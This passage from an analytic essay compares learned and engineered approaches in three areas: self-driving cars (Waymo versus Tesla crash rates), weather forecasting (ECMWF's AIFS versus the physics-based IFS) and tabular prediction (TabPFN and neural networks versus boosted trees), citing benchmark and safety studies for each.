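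A pure end-to-end system has no such division. One network turns sensor data into steering commands, as ALVINN did. Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end design a few years ago. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, on the reason. The modular code had been easier to debug, but writing human values into it was "really difficult".

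Most of the driving software in both companies' cars is therefore now learned rather than hand-written. It is unclear whether the explicit road features, safety checks, detailed maps and laser sensors are still necessary. As in speech recognition, the contest is between more and less engineered forms of learning.

The best safety data are on Waymo's driverless cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared these cars with human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024, excluding motorways. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people report only some of their crashes to the police, so the researchers read the description of every incident and kept those that a reasonable person would probably have reported.

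| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All areas | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers'. The mix of cities hardly affects this comparison, because at the human rates for each city, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 190 crashes. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, but that figure overstates the technology's advantage because about half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty. Waymo may also have driven more on slow streets. Nearly half of its crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

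There is much less data on end-to-end driving without a human supervisor. Tesla removed the safety monitors from some of its robotaxis in January 2026. In June, Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* counted 14 such cars in service, when Waymo had about 3,000. The fleet then grew, and by October NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, estimated that there were about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis. It gave that estimate when it began evaluating a petition alleging that the cars were speeding in school zones.

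*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 24 crashes in nearly two million driverless miles up to September, or at least 12 per million. The comparable rate for Waymo, based on the 372 unfiltered reports that Teoh and colleagues had, is about 7 per million. Companies had to report more minor incidents when Waymo filed those reports, so the gap may be wider than it looks. But the cities and dates differ, and with only 24 crashes, Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 18 per million. A remote human operator was driving in three of the 24 crashes.

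Tesla has far more experience with cars that a person supervises, but results from those cars do not show how well the system would drive alone. In a June letter to the regulator, Senator Markey's office (2026) also objected to serious statistical problems in Tesla's safety figures.

End-to-end driving therefore lacks a full-system win, and it can only partly use its rival's add-ons. A single network could take laser data and maps as extra inputs, but it would also have to produce an explicit description of the road before a program like Waymo's could check its plans in the same way. Computing power is not an obstacle, because companies can train a large network and then teach a smaller one, which runs in the car, to imitate it.

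A forecaster using these signs would not expect pure end-to-end driving to overtake Waymo's design soon. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems had failed to meet the company's safety standard. Axios noted that strict standards would also protect Waymo's lead, and that the debate isn't settled. Tesla's record won't settle it, because Tesla also relies on cameras alone, so if its cars do badly, the cause could be the missing sensors rather than the end-to-end network. Wayve and Waabi are also developing end-to-end systems, and their results may help separate the two explanations.

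### Weather forecasting

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how wind, temperature and moisture will change. It starts from an "analysis", an estimate of the atmosphere's current state that combines recent observations with an earlier short forecast. The incumbent is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the intergovernmental European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

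Researchers published exploratory work on learned weather forecasts in 2018. Over the next few years Google, Huawei and NVIDIA built models that outperformed the leading physics-based ones on many standard scores, as *AIFS* (2024) recounts. ECMWF then built its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which ran on trial from October 2023 and became fully operational on 25 February 2025.

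*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The researchers first trained the network on single steps, using data from 1979 to 2022. They then made it forecast from its own predictions, up to 12 steps in a row, so that it learned to handle its own errors. Training took about three days on a supercomputer, and a ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

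ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that the learned model's medium-range errors are 5% to 15% lower than those of the IFS for most variables, both at the surface and higher up. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that its wave height forecasts had about 10% less error than those of ECMWF's physical wave model, which makes its six-day forecast about as good as the physical model's five-day forecast.

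ECMWF also runs ensembles, which are sets of slightly different forecasts that show how uncertain the outlook is. The learned ensemble was up to 25% better than the physical one, although ECMWF found it worse high in the atmosphere, for example at predicting temperature about 16 kilometres up. Its five-day forecasts typically have 10% to 20% fewer large temperature errors outside the tropics in winter, but Haiden (2026) notes that they aren't always better over Europe.

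The learned model still depends on the physical one for its data. ECMWF trained it first on ERA5, its reconstruction of past weather from old observations and a physical model, and then on analyses from the IFS. Every live forecast also starts from an IFS analysis. When ECMWF upgraded the IFS in May 2026, it had to retrain the learned model. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the retrained version did better than the old one in tests where both started from the new analysis. A separate ECMWF project forecasts directly from observations, but *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as research.

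Another limit is that the trial version of AIFS predicted light rain too often and falls of more than 10 millimetres too seldom. One reason is its coarser grid, with points about 28 kilometres apart compared with 11 for the IFS. Another is that training minimised the squared error. Suppose a storm will drop 20 millimetres on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast that picks one town has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 800 if it is wrong, which averages 400. A forecast of 10 millimetres for both towns always has a total of 200, so training favours it, even though neither town will get 10 millimetres.

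The trial version also predicted negative rainfall, and sometimes more rain from convection (rising warm air) than in total. Moldovan and colleagues corrected this by building simple constraints into the network. It now predicts the convective share as a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the total. The constraints made the rain forecasts more accurate and more consistent, so some expert knowledge still helped.

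By 2023 learned weather models had the two signs that best fitted the older cases. They had beaten complete physical systems on the accepted scores, and they could use the physical systems' most valuable product, the analysis, as their input. They also took little compute to run. Someone applying the signs then would have reached the right answer about two years before AIFS became operational. Someone applying them in 2018 would have found no win over a complete system and expected nothing soon, but learned models led on many scores about five years later.

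AIFS counts as a crossover here because it replaces the central component, the step from today's weather to tomorrow's. It is still undecided whether a learned system can also replace the physical model in producing the analysis, or match that model on the most extreme weather.

### Tables of mixed data

Many practical predictions start from a table in which each row is a case, such as a loan, and the columns mix numbers with categories. For two decades the method to beat has been boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions, such as whether income is above a certain amount, and gives one prediction to each final group. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors that remain:

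*F*ₘ(*x*) = *F*ₘ₋₁(*x*) + ν *h*ₘ(*x*)

*F*ₘ is the prediction after *m* trees, *h*ₘ is the newest tree, and ν scales its correction. Suppose a house sold for 300,000 and the starting prediction is the average price, 200,000. The first tree puts the house in a group whose average error is 80,000. If ν is 0.1, the prediction rises by 8,000 to 208,000, and the next tree is fitted to the remaining errors.

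Decision trees suit tabular data because each split depends only on the order of the values in a column, so a few enormous incomes do not disturb them. A neural network multiplies every input by a weight, so the columns need careful preparation.

Researchers have repeatedly announced that neural networks had overtaken boosted trees. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists three papers from 2021 that found networks better and three from 2022 that found trees better. In one of the 2022 papers, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux used 45 data sets of around 10,000 rows and concluded that trees were better at fitting irregular patterns.

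Small tests explain some of the disagreement. One of the 2021 papers used only 11 data sets. If two methods are equally good, each has about an 11% chance of winning on at least 8 of the 11 by luck. When Jiang and colleagues drew random samples of fewer than 50 data sets from their much larger collection, the ranking changed a great deal from one sample to the next. Researchers who choose their own data sets can easily find a collection on which their method wins.

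TabPFN, whose second version Hollmann and colleagues published in 2025, works differently from earlier networks. Its developers trained a transformer on millions of artificial tables. When given a new table, the transformer reads the rows with known answers alongside the rows without them, and predicts the missing answers without further training. Version 2 handles up to about 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and its developers tested it on around 140 real data sets.

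Independent tests support part of the case for TabPFN. *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark with 51 data sets, found that pre-trained models such as TabPFN did best on small tables. Ordinary neural networks had caught up with boosted trees, but only when they were given more computing time and several versions of a network were combined. Mixtures of different kinds of model did best of all.

Jiang and colleagues then assembled 3,030 data sets, by far the largest collection yet. TabPFN could run on 1,815 of them. The table shows how often the best model from each family came first on those 1,815.

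| Family | Models entered | Data sets won | Average rows in the data sets won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 3 | 31.6% | 6,144 |
| Ordinary neural networks | 4 | 33.9% | 8,260 |
| TabPFN version 2 | 1 | 34.5% | 2,773 |

TabPFN, boosted trees and ordinary networks won nearly equal shares of the data sets, but TabPFN did better than its share indicates. It had one entry, while the other families had three or four chances to win each data set. It also had the best average rank, followed by boosted trees and then ordinary networks.

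But the conditions may have hurt the trees. All the models ran with standard settings, which gave the trees only 100 rounds of boosting. Jiang and colleagues also trimmed the extreme values from every numerical column and evened out the rest, which removes some of the irregularity that trees handle well. Even so, trees did best on the data sets with the most skewed columns. They were also much faster than the ordinary networks. The comparison leaves out the 1,215 data sets that TabPFN did not run on.

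In 2021 the signs would have worked only if applied strictly. Neural networks did not take over tabular data, although their earlier wins in images, speech and translation suggested they would. Published tests also seemed to show them winning as full systems, and only requiring a shared test on data their supporters had not picked would have prevented a false alarm. For TabPFN in 2025, the signs suggest a lead on small tables but give no reason to expect one on large tables, which fits the results so far.

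That verdict may already be out of date. Jiang and colleagues tested TabPFN 2, and by October 2026 researchers were using versions 2.5, 2.6 and 3 and a rival, TabICLv2. *Scenario Generalization and Sector Transfer in Real Surface Irrigation Surrogate Modelling* (2026), an applied study that includes these newer models, still treats three boosted-tree programs as the strong practical baselines. When a model cannot hold a whole table, the study gives it a sample of the rows. No independent test has yet compared the new versions with well-tuned trees on thousands of data sets.
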